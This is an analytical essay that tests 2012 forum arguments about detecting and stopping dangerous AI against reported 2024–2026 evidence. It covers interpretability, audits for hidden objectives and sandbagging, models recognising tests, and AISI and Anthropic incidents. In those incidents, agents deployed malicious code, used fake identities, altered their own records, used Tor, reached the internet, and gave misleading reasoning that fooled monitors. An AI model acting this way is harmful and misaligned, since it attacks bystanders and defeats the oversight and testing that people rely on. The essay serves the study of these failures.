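Nesov replied, "You notice behavior, not intentions." He thought an AI would be stupid to signal intentions that people would condemn. If it avoided any convincingly threatening move, nobody could persuade the world to disrupt the whole economy to get rid of it. Viliam Bur expected the AI to act friendly during its early, fragile phase. It might give people a cure for cancer and keep its discoveries about self-improvement secret.

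Another commenter doubted that the AI would understand itself. It could wrongly believe its successor shared its goals, just as people could wrongly believe the AI they had built was friendly. Loup-vaillant worried that even if every serious laboratory contained its AI, someone careless who had read the published research might build another and let it out.

Nesov's reply only works if people can't read an AI's plans directly. If they can find a plan in the code, they don't have to wait for the AI to act on it.

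### Reading a network

In 2012, many AI programs still consisted largely of rules that people had written. If a trading program bought shares whenever the price fell by 5%, a programmer could find the line that made it do so. A language model has no such line. Its developers write a program that trains it by adjusting its parameters little by little until its output improves, without anyone choosing the individual values.

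Developers can look at every parameter in a network, but each is a number that means nothing by itself, and a person reading one per second would need almost 32,000 years to get through a trillion. The network's neurons, the small units that combine these numbers, are not much easier to interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

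Interpretability researchers try to separate these overlapping concepts. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. There can be millions of features, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any one input, so a person only has to look at a few.

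In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that feature up made the model keep mentioning the bridge and even claim to be it. But the researchers had found only some of the model's features, and they estimated that finding all of them this way would take far more computing power than training the model did.

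A year later, Anthropic's researchers traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. It was presumably repeating explanations of addition from its training text rather than trying to deceive anyone, since it had no better access to its own workings than people have to theirs. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

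### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested fairly directly whether people could discover a model's hidden aim. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. They trained the model on fake documents describing 52 odd biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and taught it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, so it had learned the general aim.

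Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and did not find it. This supports Kruel, because access to the parameters and training data let the teams find the objective. However, the teams knew they were looking for something, and the training data contained documents that openly described the odd preferences. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

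Other experiments have had mixed results. In 2024 Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger and found that a simple measurement of their internal activity almost always revealed when they were about to misbehave. In 2025 the company had AI agents repeat the search for the hidden objective. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many investigations found it in 42%.

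In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a similar game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained some of five models to sandbag, and another team tried ten ways of detecting it but could not reliably tell which models were doing it. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising than studying their answers. Training each model a little further on a correct example worked best. The sandbagging models then showed their full ability, but some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so they could be mistaken for ones that were.

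Researchers had planted the fault in all these cases. In 2026, Anthropic had to investigate real misconduct by Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked outside computers during a security test. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that these computers were simulated, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it had believed this. The company had all the model's parameters and a full transcript, but *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) reports only weak evidence from interpretability work that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state or overstated its confidence.

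Kruel's claim that an AI can't lie to people who can inspect it is *contradicted*, at least for the kind of AI that developers build. The makers of Mythos 5 could inspect all of it but could not settle whether it had meant what it wrote. Better interpretability could still prove him right, and the success of the three teams in 2025 is a reason to hope it will.

His argument about prediction has a related flaw. He thought an AI would either understand its own workings, in which case people could understand them too, or be unable to improve itself efficiently. But today's models can't read their own parameters either, and they still help build their successors much as human researchers do, by writing code, running experiments and testing the results. The claim is only *weakened*, because nobody has seen the very fast self-improvement Kruel was discussing, and that might require deeper understanding.

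He had a good point, though, that an AI with goals of its own would have the same problem as its makers. It could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals, which might make it reluctant to build one.

### Models that suspect a test

If people can't read an AI's intentions, they have to judge it by its behavior, which before release mostly means its behavior in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The institute also finds newer models harder to monitor in general.

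A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would break the rules in a share m of situations that it takes to be real, but never in one that it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes a share a of its tests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is:

chance of passing all n = (1 − (1 − a)m)ⁿ

Suppose m is 30% and n is 10. A model that recognizes 2% of the tests has a 3% chance of passing them all, so ten clean results would be strong evidence against a fault this common. A model that recognizes 96% of them has an 89% chance, so ten clean results would be almost no evidence against it. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 is not quite the same as a, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then decide that it isn't. A well-behaved model can also recognize a test, so recognizing one doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

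Some test results are already hard to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models for AISI in simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 misbehaved most, and its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models behaved much better, but their reasoning mentioned this possibility far more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

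Models may also suspect that their environment is fake. In the same challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was correct because another AI was writing them. But models sometimes state this during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that it happened in 0.76% of the company's internal use of its models. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has stated that its environment is fake.

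Agents can learn a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

How an AI behaves when it can't rule out a test depends on what kind of test it suspects. If it thinks someone may be judging its conduct, it has a reason to behave well. But if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise full of imaginary people, it may feel free to attack them, even though some of them may be real.

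### The attack in July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident during the institute's routine comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

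Between July 25 and 28, some agents targeted real people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 chose an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and researched its maintainers. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the code.

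One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was also wary of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for suspicious files. AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its security team's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

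AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test.

In the 2012 thread, one commenter thought Tor would let a rogue AI stay anonymous, while asr thought determined defenders could trace it anyway. In July 2026, the agent's use of Tor led to its detection. Tor can hide a sender from the rest of the internet, but AISI was watching its own network and could see that something on it was using Tor.

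The incident is good evidence for part of Kruel's objection. The maintainer, the cautious stranger and the security team all responded well, and none of them needed to know what the AI was thinking. But the activity had started about three days before the alarm, at an institute whose job is to look for this kind of behavior. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the alarm that caught one of them was a general one. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow, and that human vigilance had determined the outcome.

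The incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected this. A government body found the incident, and its report embarrassed the institute as well as the developers.

### Replaying the attack

At first, AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had known it was attacking real people, because the model had often called them "personas". To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, an agent replaces its full history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers rewrote this summary to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They simulated everything the model did next, so nobody was at risk.

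The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer. Once they had added about four pieces of evidence to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 pieces of evidence in the summary. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

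Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it used its most common argument, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to help write code. In 12% of its answers, the model argued that the world must be fake because its clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they saw supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favors conclusions that let a model finish its task.

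Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison frequently attacked after stating that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it may have suspected an alignment test. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

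These replays address Nesov's argument as well as Kruel's. Nesov imagined an AI that knows what it wants and conceals it. Mythos 5 wrote down its reasoning at length, and its makers could read all of it, but the reasoning was misleading, and a reader might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Anthropic had already tested this possibility on a similar incident of its own and reported the result in September. One of its monitors, an AI that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the attack because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

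### Escapes and open doors

CyberScoop points out that AISI had allowed its agents onto the internet, so its case was not an escape. The clearest escape involved OpenAI's models. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) describes how models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got from an isolated research environment to the internet. They identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the test and targeted it, which began the hack in which hundreds of agents worked together. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats the incident as an early case in which dangerous abilities and loss of control made each other worse.

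According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Anthropic's agents got out because the security company Irregular had mistakenly connected their tests to the internet. Irregular made the same mistake with tests of OpenAI's models. Anthropic, which had told its models that they had no internet access, has found four incidents.

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning stated about the targets |
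|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database | They were simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, and stopped when it realized they were real | They belonged to a full replica of the internet |
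| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and could not | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this case in depth |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic announced the first three incidents on July 30 after searching roughly 141,000 records of tests. That search missed a January incident in which Opus 4.6 broke into other people's computers. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records to give to METR.

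Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

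Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a fault this serious. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, so the problem is not limited to one company's methods.

Kruel's claim that an AI's goals would be "under scrutiny at any time" is *contradicted*. AISI and Anthropic both cared a great deal about what their agents were doing, but they ran more tests than anyone was reading and relied partly on barriers that turned out to have gaps. Kruel seems to have pictured a team of scientists watching one AI. A developer now runs its models many millions of times, and people can examine very few of those runs closely.

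The evidence better supports his conclusion that people would eventually notice. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. It also partly corrects the usual bias in incident reports, because it included runs that nobody had suspected. Still, Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the behavior of others.

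Investigators have also found no signs of a larger plan. Anthropic found no evidence in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's systems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. However, two of the models often refused to help, so there was less of their work to judge.

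The claim that people would notice is therefore *upheld so far* for AIs that break rules openly in pursuit of a task. One agent used Tor on a monitored network, and others left records that investigators could still read months later. The claim is *untested* for an AI that understands how people are watching it and waits to act, because such an AI would have passed all these tests.

### Stopping a run and stopping a model

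Kruel was right that people can end a misbehaving run quickly. UK AISI took an hour to end its run. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. OpenAI had shut down its training service a week earlier. In both cases the AI was running on computers its operators controlled, so they had the off switch Davis wanted, and no agent kept them from using it.

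AISI then stopped allowing open internet access by default in its hacking tests, as Anthropic notes, and staff must now justify it each time. The institute is also adding monitors that can block an agent while it works, and checking that each challenge has a legitimate solution. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets a stricter principle for future tests, that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

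In its first public response, Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). It later added tests modeled on its own incidents, including a challenge with no legitimate solution, and set stricter rules for the outside companies that test its models. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did serious harm in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

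Regulators have moved more slowly. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. On December 4, eleven months after the first known break-in, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

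Both companies kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had already found that it attacked outsiders in simulations more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The companies have a reasonable defense, because customers get these models with safeguards that the testers had switched off. Anthropic says the filters on the public version of Mythos 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Still, people noticed a serious fault in several models, and nobody treated it as a reason to stop developing that kind of model.

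Kruel's claim that people could stop an AI once they noticed a threat is *upheld so far* for single runs on the operator's own machines. Nesov was thinking of a much harder case, in which the AI runs on computers all over the world and people would have to shut down much of the economy to get rid of it. A popular commercial model could be nearly as hard to stop, even on its owner's machines, if hospitals, banks and government offices depended on it. The owner would have to weigh the certain and immediate damage from a shutdown against evidence of bad intentions that might be as ambiguous as the evidence about Mythos 5. Whether people would switch off an AI in those conditions is *untested*.
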